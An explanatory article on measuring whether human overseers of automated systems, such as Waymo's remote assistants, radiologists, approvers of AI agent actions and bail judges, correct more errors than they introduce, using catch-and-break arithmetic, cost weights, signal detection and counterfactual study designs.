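# Do human overseers make automated systems safer, and how can it be measured?

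## What does a human overseer of an automated system do?

A human overseer of an automated system can approve, stop, change or reverse what the system decides. The system may drive a car, read an X-ray, remove posts from a social network or run commands on a computer. Companies and lawmakers put overseers in place because software makes mistakes that a person might notice. But overseers also let errors through, and sometimes they overturn correct decisions.

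Both possibilities came up within a few months in Austin, Texas. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a driverless car run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, met a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped. The car stopped, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

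The previous autumn, a software fault had caused Waymo's cars to pass school buses. A release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, some cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus wrongly detected that they were in its way and drove on. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes the fault. Waymo knew of 12 citations and recalled the software in 3,067 cars. Someone watching those cars, ready to press a stop button, might have kept them still.

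Waymo's remote assistants answer specific requests from the car and do not monitor it continuously, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). About 70 were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. They cannot stop an error unless the car sends a request about it. The software can also reject their advice, so the January incident was partly the software's fault, and the car might have moved even without the wrong answer. In November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the fault, because most of the known incidents came after Waymo said the repair was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

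One wrong answer does not show that the assistants make Waymo's cars more dangerous. That would require knowing how often their answers prevent harm and how often they cause it, compared with the same cars operating without assistants. Outsiders don't even know how often remote staff step in. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, an inquiry that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey began in February 2026, asked seven self-driving companies for this figure, and all seven refused to disclose it. All seven also gave assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, which the senator's office doubts after the Austin incident.

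To judge whether an overseer makes a system safer, the relevant comparison is with the same system running unsupervised. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and they warn that overseers can introduce errors and biases of their own. They describe three increasingly demanding levels of success. An overseer may take over when the system fails, may spot and override its wrong outputs, or may do this while leaving its good outputs alone, up to the point where person and machine together outperform either one alone. Safety doesn't require outperforming both, because an overseer who improves on the system's results helps even where an expert working without the machine would do better still.

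### Four roles, and one in reverse

Overseers differ in what they see and in when they can act.

| Role | What the person sees | When the person acts | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action beforehand | An action that the system proposes | Before it takes effect | The action does not happen |
| Watching and taking over | The system at work | While it runs | The system carries on |
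| Deciding after machine advice | The case and the machine's recommendation | Before there is a final decision | The case stays undecided |
| Reviewing on appeal | A past decision and an objection to it | After it has taken effect | The decision stands |

The last column marks the sharpest difference. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares a person whose approval the system needs to a gate, and a person who can choose whether to step in to a switch. On an older scale of automation, these roles are one level apart. At level 5 the computer acts only if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that this small step gives the person a different kind of role. If the person stops paying attention, a system that needs approval stops working, while one that only allows a veto keeps running with its errors uncorrected.

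Human overseers often approve an AI agent's actions before it takes them. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions, such as running commands or using websites. The agent proposes an action and waits for a person to allow it. The person has time to think, but may see only one step of a longer plan.

A safety driver in a self-driving test car watches the road and takes over the driving, prompted only by what they notice. Some events happen too fast for them to react. Baum and Laux give the example of automatic emergency braking, where a human can adjust the settings in advance but cannot correct the car in the moment.

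A radiologist who reads a mammogram with a software suggestion on the screen decides after seeing the machine's advice. The software never acts by itself, so "the system alone" has to mean following its advice every time. That comparison can be artificial, but it is needed to measure what the radiologist added.

Appeals come later still. When someone complains that their post was deleted, a moderator looks at it again and can restore it. The moderator sees only contested decisions, and restoring a post doesn't undo any harm the deletion has already done. Baum and Laux also discuss people who review a system's logs every day or week. These reviewers correct the system's future behaviour, whereas an appeal can reverse an individual decision.

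Real jobs do not always fit one row of the table. The work of Waymo's remote assistants is closest to approving beforehand, but the car decides when to ask them and can reject their answer.

In hospitals the roles are often reversed, and software checks a person's decisions. For example, a doctor orders a drug and the prescribing software warns that the patient may be allergic to it. The doctor still makes the final decision, and can either change the order or dismiss the warning, which counts as an override.

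### Catches, breaks and misses

A few terms are enough to describe all of these roles. Suppose a bank's software blocks card payments it classifies as fraud and allows the rest, and a clerk can reverse either decision.

- An *override* is an act of the overseer that replaces or blocks the system's decision, rightly or wrongly. The clerk releases a payment that the software had blocked.
- A *catch* is an override that turns a wrong decision into a right one. The blocked payment was a customer's own holiday booking, and the clerk releases it.
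- A *break* is an override that turns a right decision into a wrong one. The blocked payment was a thief's, and the clerk releases it.
- A *miss* is a wrong decision that the overseer lets through. The software passes a thief's payment and the clerk leaves it alone.
- *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The clerk keeps a payment blocked without opening the customer's file, because the software is usually right.
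- *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is known to be more accurate. The clerk knows that the software spots fraud better than the staff do, but has seen it make one bad mistake and now goes by instinct.

When the roles are reversed, the software's warning takes the place of the decision. A doctor who dismisses a false alarm makes a catch, and one who dismisses a correct warning makes a break. Following a false alarm is a miss.

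The bank's records don't distinguish a catch from a break, because both appear as a payment that the clerk released. A high number of overrides may therefore come from a vigilant clerk or a stubborn one. The overseer's net contribution is the result with the overseer minus the result of the same system alone, measured in either decisions or harm. These two measures can lead to different conclusions, because a single large theft may cost more than dozens of delayed bookings.

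### What European law requires

The question has legal weight in the European Union. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a class that includes software for sorting job applications and for assessing whether people are creditworthy. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text of the rule as it stood on 27 July 2026. Developers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight must aim to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights", in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The developer can build the necessary measures into the system, specify them for the organisation that uses it, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

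- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, for which the Act uses the term automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

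The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can lift this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Baum and Laux would count a compulsory approver as part of the decision, not strictly as an overseer of it. The Act treats both roles as human oversight. This broader definition is more useful for measurement because an approver, like any other overseer, can catch the system's errors, miss them, or change a correct output to a wrong one.

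Article 14 warns overseers about trusting the system too much but not about trusting it too little. It lets them override the system but sets no test of whether their overrides are right. A company could satisfy the listed points with an overseer who introduces more errors than they correct, though it would be hard to argue that such oversight served its stated aim.

The rule does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but in June 2026 the Council of the EU gave final approval to an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed it. The new dates in the Council's *Timeline* are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. The amending law attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that will enforce the rules. It does not change the wording of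 Article 14, but for some AI in regulated products it allows the Commission to limit the article's application where product law already gives equivalent or higher protection.

### Twelve assumptions about oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority that monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, doubts that putting a person in place is enough. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists twelve common assumptions that it calls wrong. Two concern the technology:

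- The system will operate within specific, predetermined conditions. Real roads have missing or damaged markings.
- The system will hand control to a person in unusual situations. It may have no mechanism for recognising its own limits.

Seven concern the way people and machines interact:

- Automation does not influence human judgement. A recommendation shapes the options that a person considers.
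- There is no automated decision-making if a human supervises the system. A person who accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it makes the decision automated in effect.
- Overseers have the authority to decide. Some fear the consequences of an override, or feel unqualified to make one.
- Systems that combine human and machine work better. They can combine the weaknesses of both.
- Overseers have suitable mechanisms for overriding. The interface may show too little, or respond too slowly.
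- Transparency and explainable AI improve oversight. An explanation of routine decisions may not expose the exceptional case, and it can make a flawed system look sound.
- Human oversight can help address the system's shortcomings. Subtle faults escape even trained people, and reliance on a human check can discourage proper testing.

The last three concern human behaviour:

- Overseers know what to do. Many organisations give them no clear protocol for stepping in.
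- Overseers are able to do the task. People are bad at taking control suddenly in an emergency, and the EDPS cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves humans to supervise a machine installed because it does the job better than they do.
- Overseers have "fitting intentions", meaning a commitment to reduce risk with everyone's interests in mind. Their employer's targets may pull the other way.

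The EDPS gives a real case for each assumption. In Poland, employment advisers were formally allowed to override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories of support, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to review automated welfare debt notices, but many passed them on without a proper check because management rewarded volume. These cases show that each assumption can fail, but not how often. The EDPS's explanations are also milder than the word "wrong" suggests. On explainable AI, for instance, it says that the assumption can sometimes mislead.

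A system's designer cannot control much of the list. A developer can add a stop button, but only the employer can give staff the time to look and the authority to press it. Most of the twelve also explain why an overseer fails to act, which leads to misses. The list covers harm from acting wrongly mainly under the assumption that humans and machines work better together. There, the EDPS quotes a warning by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and colleagues that slow humans can hold up a fast algorithm and biased humans can undermine a consistent one.

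## How do you calculate whether an overseer corrects more than they break?

You can calculate an overseer's net contribution by sorting every decision according to whether the system was right and whether the final decision was right. An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows how. In it, 240 people judged whether the price in a used-car advert was reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 adverts with an AI model's recommendation on the screen, for a total of 3,840 decisions. Three car experts had determined the right answers, and the researchers chose adverts so that the AI was right exactly 75% of the time.

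| | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **System right** | Rightly left alone: 54.2% | Break: 20.8% |
| **System wrong** | Catch: 9.7% | Miss: 15.3% |

Accuracy is the share of decisions that are right. The top row gives the accuracy of the system alone: 54.2% + 20.8% = 75%. The left column gives the accuracy with the overseer: 54.2% + 9.7% = 63.9%. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, write out both sums in general form. The cell for decisions rightly left alone appears in both, so it drops out when you subtract one from the other:

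accuracy with the overseer − accuracy of the system alone = (catches − breaks) / all decisions

For the cars, this is 9.7 − 20.8, a loss of 11.1 percentage points, so the participants would have done better by following the AI every time. The formula leaves out misses, which are errors the overseer fails to correct, because the system would have made the same mistakes on its own.

### Two options, or more

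The car buyers had only two options, so every override either replaced a wrong answer with the right one (a catch) or replaced the right answer with a wrong one (a break). The share of overrides that are catches is the override precision. If a catch gains as much as a break loses, an overseer choosing between two options improves the result only if their override precision is above 50%. The car buyers' override precision was 32%.

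With three or more options, an overseer can replace one wrong answer with another. Suppose hospital software sends patients home, to a ward or to intensive care, and a nurse overrides it 100 times. The software was wrong in 60 of those cases and right in 40. Of the 60 patients it misplaced, the nurse sends 30 to the right place and 30 to a different wrong place. The nurse therefore corrects 30 decisions and breaks 40, a net loss of ten, even though the software was wrong in most of the cases the nurse changed.

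The formula with catches and breaks still holds here, but the "more than half" rule is now necessary and may not be enough. If the overseer finds the right answer in a share *s* of the overridden cases where the system was wrong, the system has to be wrong in more than 1/(1 + *s*) of all overridden cases for the overrides to improve accuracy. That threshold is half when *s* is 1, and two thirds when *s* is one half. Replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't change accuracy, but it can change the harm. For example, a patient who needs intensive care is safer if the overseer sends them to a ward when the system would have sent them home.

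### Why the override rate says so little

The override rate is the share of the system's decisions that the overseer overrides. It is easy to collect, because nobody has to find out who was right. With two options, it relates to accuracy like this:

change in accuracy = override rate × (2 × override precision − 1)

The override rate limits how large the overseer's effect can be, and the precision determines whether that effect is good or bad. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an AI is right two thirds of the time and people override one third of its recommendations. The final accuracy can be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which ones they override.

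Real overseers with similar override rates have also had opposite effects. The car buyers overrode 30.5% of recommendations and made the results worse. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decided whether to require cash bail from people who had been arrested or release them without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report that the judge went against a risk-assessment tool in 232 of the 948 cases where the court had supplied its recommendation, or 24.5%. Following the tool every time would have produced more wrong decisions than the judge made, whether the researchers counted missed court dates or new violent crimes. The researchers could not fill in the four cells directly, because nobody sees how a person given cash bail would have behaved without it. They could still infer the comparison because the cases in which the judge saw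 the recommendation were chosen at random.

### An overseer who can only block

A person who approves an AI agent's actions often cannot correct them, only stop them. The system alone would carry out every action, so each dangerous action is an error by the system. Stopping it is a catch, and stopping a sound action is a break, or a wrong block. These two rarely matter equally, so the calculation needs costs:

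- *p* is the share of actions that are dangerous.
- *h* is the catch rate, the share of dangerous actions that the overseer stops.
- *f* is the wrong-block rate, the share of sound actions that the overseer stops.
- *L* is the harm from a dangerous action that goes ahead.
- *c* is the cost of a wrong block.
- *r* is the cost of reviewing one action.

Out of all actions, a share *p·h* are dangerous ones that the overseer stops, and each saves *L*. A share (1 − *p*)·*f* are sound ones that the overseer stops, and each costs *c*. Every action costs *r* to review, whatever the overseer decides. So:

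value per action = *p·h·L* − (1 − *p*)·*f·c* − *r*

The overseer is worth having when this is above zero. If reviewing costs nothing, the value is exactly zero when:

*L* / *c* = (1 − *p*)·*f* / (*p·h*)

The right-hand side, the break-even ratio, is the number of wrong blocks for each dangerous action caught. For the overseer to at least break even, a dangerous action has to do at least that many times as much harm as a wrong block.

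Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 50 are dangerous. The overseer stops 60% of the dangerous actions and 2% of the sound ones. The overseer therefore catches 30 dangerous actions, misses 20, and wrongly blocks 199 of the 9,950 sound ones. Only 30 of the 229 overrides are correct, an override precision of 13%. The agent alone would have been right 99.5% of the time, and with the overseer this falls to 97.8%.

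This overseer lowers accuracy, because it wrongly blocks 199 safe actions for every 30 dangerous ones it stops. But if reviews cost nothing, it is still worth having when a dangerous action does more than about 6.6 times (199 ÷ 30) as much harm as a wrong block. If a wrong block wastes ten minutes of an engineer's time, a dangerous action only has to do as much harm as wasting a little over an hour of it. Deleting a company's customer records would do far more harm than that.

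The answer can depend entirely on the weight given to each kind of error. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled software that decides which of a coding agent's actions to send to a person. The model gives a false alarm a weight of 1, letting through an action that needed approval a weight of 5, and letting through one that should never run a weight of 50. With a weight of 50, the overseer in the example prevents 1,500 units of harm and causes 199 by wrongly blocking actions. With a weight of 5, the overseer prevents only 150 units and so does 49 more units of harm than good. Turan chose these weights rather than measuring them, and points out that the 50-to-1 ratio pushed the model towards sending almost everything to a person.

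Review time can matter more than wrong blocks. If reading one action counts as a tenth of a wrong block, 10,000 reviews count as 1,000 wrong blocks. Adding the 199 actual wrong blocks brings the total to 1,199 and raises the break-even ratio from 6.6 to about 40. The overseer's decisions haven't changed, but most of the total now comes from reading harmless actions.

### Finding the costs

Medical researchers use the same arithmetic to judge diagnostic tests. They add up the benefit of the true positives, subtract the harm of the false positives, and divide by the number of patients. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* credits the idea to Peirce and warns that the benefit and the harm are unknown in most applications.

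One way around this is to ask people how much risk they would accept. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer was 20% or more. At 20%, a biopsy is four times as likely to be needless as to find cancer. By choosing that threshold, he treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as a needless biopsy.

The same question works for an AI agent. A company that would block any action with at least a 20% chance of being dangerous is treating *L* as four times *c*. The 30 catches in the example are then worth 120 wrong blocks, but the overseer made 199, so the overseer isn't worth having. If the company would block at a 10% chance, it is treating *L* as nine times *c*. The catches are then worth 270 wrong blocks, and the overseer is worth having. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step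 guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, recommend judging a test across a range of such preferences. If an organisation publishes its overseer's break-even ratio, readers can judge the overseer using their own values of *L* and *c*.

### Wrong blocks that cause harm

The example assumes that wrongly blocking an action only causes a delay. That is reasonable if the agent was renaming a file and the engineer can let it try again, but not if it was installing an urgent security update. A safety driver who brakes for no reason can cause a crash, and a doctor who withholds the right drug can injure the patient.

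These blocks should be weighted separately. Suppose 20 of the 199 wrong blocks each cause as much harm as a dangerous action would have. They cancel out 20 of the 30 catches, so the remaining ten catches have to outweigh the other 179 wrong blocks, and the break-even ratio rises from 6.6 to 17.9. If 30 of the wrong blocks were this harmful, the overseer would do more harm than good however high *L* was, because those blocks would cause as much serious harm as the catches prevented, and the other wrong blocks would still waste time.

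Dangerous actions also differ in how much harm they do. An overseer might catch 30 small slips and miss the one command that wipes a database, so *L* should be the average harm of the actions the overseer stopped, which may be lower than the average for all dangerous actions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) make a related argument against counting all errors equally in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They measure errors by the payoff lost, so choosing wrongly between a person's answer and an AI's is a small mistake when the two were about equally likely to be right and a large one when one was much more likely to be right.

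### Telling cases apart, and being quick to block

An overseer can stop more dangerous actions by getting better at recognising danger or by blocking more actions of every kind. Signal detection theory distinguishes between the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs.

The theory assumes that every action arouses some level of suspicion in the overseer. Dangerous actions arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, and some sound actions look worse than some dangerous ones. The overseer blocks whatever exceeds a certain threshold. The distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations, is called *d′* ("d-prime"). It describes how well the overseer can tell the groups apart, wherever they set the threshold. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026),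 in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the formula:

*d′* = Φ⁻¹(catch rate) − Φ⁻¹(wrong-block rate)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A catch rate of 60% becomes 0.25 and a wrong-block rate of 2% becomes −2.05, so *d′* in the example is about 2.3. In the table below, only the threshold varies, while *d′* and the 10,000 actions stay the same. The last two columns give the overseer's value in units of one wrong block, assuming reviews are free and calculated from unrounded figures.

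| Wrong-block rate | Catch rate | Catches | Wrong blocks | Override precision | Value if *L* = 5*c* | Value if *L* = 50*c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22% | 11 | 10 | 52% | +44 | +532 |
| 2% | 60% | 30 | 199 | 13% | −49 | +1,301 |
| 10% | 85% | 42 | 995 | 4% | −783 | +1,124 |

Which of these thresholds is best depends on how much worse a dangerous action is than a wrong block. If it is only five times as bad, the overseer should hardly ever step in. If it is fifty times as bad, the middle row is the best of the three. Peh and colleagues also give a rule for the ideal threshold. In the notation used here, the overseer should block once the evidence is (1 − *p*)/*p* × *c*/*L* times as likely to come from a dangerous action as from a sound one. If one action in 200 is dangerous, this ratio is about 4 when *L* is fifty times *c*, and about 40 when *L* is five times *c*.

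An overseer with good judgement can still have a low override precision if dangerous actions are rare. In an experiment described in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, half of the products were faulty, and an alarm with a *d′* of 2.6 was right 90% of the times it signalled a fault. In the worked example, only one action in 200 is dangerous, so if the overseer overrides even a small share of the sound actions, those mistaken overrides outnumber the catches. The same overseer would have a precision of 97% if half the actions were dangerous, so the precision measured in a test with many planted dangers needs correcting for the real rate.

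In the car experiment, the group that was more accurate overall caught fewer of the AI's errors. One group saw only the AI's overall recommendation. The other also saw separate assessments based on the photographs and the technical details, with explanations. The second group was right 66.9% of the time, against 61.8% for the first. It caught 35.4% of the AI's wrong recommendations, against 43.8%, and overrode 22.6% of the correct ones, against 32.2%. The formula gives a *d′* of about 0.3 for the first group and 0.4 for the second, so both were poor at telling good advice from bad. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the fuller display made people agree with the AI more often without helping them recognise its errors. Because the AI was right 75% of the time, agreeing more often was enough to raise accuracy.

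*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that two designs can give equally good results while leading users to set different thresholds, and finds that this can affect experts too.

The method has limits when there are few planted errors or few false alarms. An overseer who stops all five of five planted errors has a catch rate of 100%, which makes *d′* infinite. Peh and colleagues use a standard correction that adds a half to the number of catches and one to the number of errors, so five out of five becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 92%. A wrong-block rate close to zero causes a different problem, which *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes in research on attention. People watching for rare events detect fewer of them as time passes. If their false alarms rise as well, they have become worse at telling events from non-events, whereas a fall in false alarms means they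 have become more reluctant to respond. But if they made almost no false alarms at the start, the number can't fall much further, and researchers cannot separate the two explanations.

### Could the difference be luck?

An overseer with a few more catches than breaks may just have been lucky. McNemar's test checks for this when researchers know, for each case, both what the system decided and what the final decision was. It ignores all the cases where the overseer made no difference to whether the answer was right. If the overseer had no real effect on accuracy, each remaining case would be equally likely to be a catch or a break, like the toss of a coin. The test statistic is:

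*z* = (catches − breaks) / √(catches + breaks)

Chance alone produces a *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time. The 10,000-action example gives −11.2, so chance is extremely unlikely to explain the fall in accuracy.

The formula is only approximate when there are few overrides. For an overseer with seven catches and one break, the exact calculation gives the chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, in eight coin tosses, which is 7.0%. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) finds this calculation too cautious and recommends a "mid-*p*" version, which subtracts the probability of exactly one break (3.1%) and gives 3.9%. In the paper's 9,595 scenarios, the mid-*p* test never gave false positives more often than the intended 5%.

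McNemar's test assumes that the cases are independent. The car buyers' decisions were not, because the 240 people drew their adverts from the same pool of 64, and some adverts were much harder than others. Using McNemar's test on all 3,840 decisions could have made the result look more certain than it was. Mishra and colleagues instead used a statistical model that allows for this dependence.

### What each figure leaves out

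Researchers often report one or two of these figures without the others. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure people's use of AI advice, found 16 studies that reported the accuracy of the final decisions, which does not show whether people were right to follow the AI in particular cases. Thirteen studies measured how often people accepted wrong advice (misses). Just eight measured how often people rejected correct advice (breaks), although only breaks make the result worse than the system alone.

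| Figure | Value in the 10,000-action example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 2.3% | Whether the overrides were right |
| Override precision | 13% | The 20 dangerous actions that went ahead |
| Catch rate | 60% | Wrong blocks; an overseer who blocks everything scores 100% |
| Wrong-block rate | 2% | Misses; an overseer who blocks nothing scores a perfect 0% |
| Accuracy with the overseer | 97.8% | The 99.5% that the agent would have reached alone |
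| Change in accuracy | −1.7 points | The higher cost of a dangerous action |
| *d′* | 2.3 | Where the overseer sets the threshold, and how rare danger is |
| McNemar's *z* | −11.2 | How many cases there were in all, and what each error costs |
| Break-even ratio | 6.6 | The real costs, including the cost of reviewing |

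## How can you know what would have happened without the override?

Whether an override corrects a mistake or introduces one depends on how the system's own decision would have turned out, and the override usually prevents anyone from finding out. Bail hearings are the standard example. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until the trial or must stay in jail. In some US courts, an algorithm first estimates the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and recommends release or detention. The judge can override either recommendation.

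| Algorithm recommends | Judge chooses | What anyone can learn | Catch or break? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | How the defendant behaved | No override |
| Release | Detention | Nothing about how the defendant would have behaved | Unknown |
| Detention | Release | How the defendant behaved | Catch if they behaved well, break if not |
| Detention | Detention | Nothing about how the defendant would have behaved | No override |

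Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this the *selective labels problem* in 2017. A "label" is a known outcome, and the judge's choices determine which cases get one.

Using released defendants to estimate how detained defendants with the same risk score would have behaved can be misleading, because a judge may have detained someone over a fact that the score leaves out, such as a threat to a witness. If such judgements are sound, the detained defendants were more dangerous than the released ones with the same score, and the comparison makes a good judge look needlessly harsh. Without any assumption about how detained defendants would have behaved, almost any answer is possible. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, calculated the extremes for 62 bail judges, supposing first that no detained defendant would have misbehaved and then that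 all of them would. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

Researchers have five main ways to narrow that range.

| Design | How it fills the gap | What it assumes | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing lenient and strict decision makers | Cases go to them at random, so lenient ones reveal outcomes that strict ones hide | Their cases are comparable, and the trend continues beyond the most lenient person | Extending the trend too far; mistaking a different aim for a lack of skill |
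| Showing or withholding the machine's advice at random | Two comparable groups of cases differ only in whether the overseer saw the advice | The advice affects outcomes only through the overseer's decision | Overseers carry lessons from one group to the other, which hides part of the effect |
| Blind expert review | Experts judge the case again without knowing the decision or the outcome | The experts see enough to find the right answer | Hindsight, if the outcome leaks out; errors that experts and overseers share |
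| Simulation | A computer model continues from the moment of the override as if nobody had stepped in | The model reproduces the system and its surroundings | Simulated people who react too well or too badly |
| Seeded errors | Researchers plant mistakes among ordinary cases | The planted mistakes resemble real ones, and the overseer can't recognise the test | Mistakes that are too obvious or too frequent |

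### Comparing lenient and strict judges

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm gives each defendant a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and another for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for anyone with a 6 on the second score, which is about 16% of cases. The judges released 54% of the defendants recommended for detention and detained 12% of those recommended for release, overriding the algorithm in 18% of cases overall. Roughly half of the overrides were therefore detentions, which leave no outcome to observe.

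The judges worked rotating shifts, so among people arrested at about the same time, chance decided which judge each person saw. If one judge had released everybody, that judge's cases would show how often defendants in general miss a court date or get arrested again before their case ends. Every other judge saw a comparable mix of people, so the same rate would apply to their defendants.

No judge reliably releases everyone, but some came close, with release rates ranging from just above 70% to over 95%. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of that judge's released defendants who misbehaved, then fitted a straight line through the points. They extended the line to a release rate of 100% and estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would misbehave if released. They then did the same for defendants at or below a given risk score, to estimate how the algorithm would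 have done if it had released exactly those people.

The final step compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, the algorithm would release the 85% with the lowest scores. The judge's leniency therefore doesn't affect the result, because a judge can do worse than the algorithm only by choosing the wrong people to release.

An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, with a standard error of about 6 points. On average, their choices raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of the judges would have done better by picking the same number of people at random, but that figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points.

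The main finding does not depend much on the straight line. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and put upper and lower limits on the rest, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The share rose to 95% against a more sophisticated algorithm, built to a design that Kleinberg and colleagues published in 2018. The Angelova study appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 with the 90% figure unchanged.

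The averages suggest that the judges detained many of the wrong people. They released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those misbehaved, which comes to 13.2 out of every 100 defendants. If 14.7 out of 100 would have misbehaved with everyone free, the 17 who stayed in jail account for only 1.5 of them, a rate of about 9%, which is lower than the rate among the people the judges released. However, an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would shift the 9% by about six percentage points. Releasing everyone would also have slightly increased total misconduct, even though the rate among those released would have fallen.

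### The judges who beat the algorithm

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify them, so Angelova and colleagues split the 62 judges into two groups. They classed a judge as low-skill if the probability of doing worse than the algorithm was at least 90%, and as high-skill otherwise. The high-skill group therefore probably includes some judges who were slightly worse than the algorithm. Its overall misconduct rate was still 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points above.

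Luck does not explain the gap, because when a judge's estimated misconduct rate was one percentage point worse than the algorithm's in the first half of their cases, it was on average 0.69 points worse in the second half.

The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar scores and criminal records. Experience, political affiliation, gender, race and a law degree did not predict skill either. Only a past in law enforcement did, with former police officers 24.6 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

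High-skill and low-skill judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. Most of it came from a report that the judges read before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. Low-skill judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact is a strong indicator of risk. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, even though that charge does predict misconduct. In a survey, low-skill judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while high-skill judges gave more to mental health, drug use and money.

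Low-skill judges also reacted to events unrelated to the defendant in front of them. Sometimes a judge saw a case in which a person had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. The judge had usually played no part in that release. Over the next four shifts, the release rate of low-skill judges was 5.6 percentage points lower, while that of high-skill judges hardly changed.

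Some of the high-skill judges' advantage may come from the release conditions they set rather than from better prediction. They were 9.3 points more likely to attach drug or alcohol conditions to a release and 12.8 points more likely to require supervision, whereas low-skill judges relied more on money bail. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, a judge who orders them will have better results even when releasing the same people. Those better results still count toward the judge's net contribution, because the system alone would not have ordered the treatment. But a court that wants to train its other judges would need to know whether to teach them to predict better or to use different conditions.

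### Judges who want something else

An algorithm that scores only misconduct will do better on that measure than a judge who also cares about other things. The judge may worry more about violence than about missed hearings, or may want to treat racial groups more equally. It is unfair to call an override made for these reasons an error, because the judge and the algorithm have different aims.

Angelova and colleagues chose bail partly because the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. They also compared judges with the algorithm on several other aims that judges might have. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent ones. About a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants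 of equal risk, but more accurate judges tended to produce smaller gaps, so a concern for fairness does not explain the poor results. Within every group they examined, by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

These checks answer the objection well for aims that court data can measure. But a judge who is more lenient with parents of young children without saying so could still look unskilled on every check. Where the law allows several aims, as in sentencing, the method cannot distinguish a judge who lacks skill from one who is pursuing a different aim.

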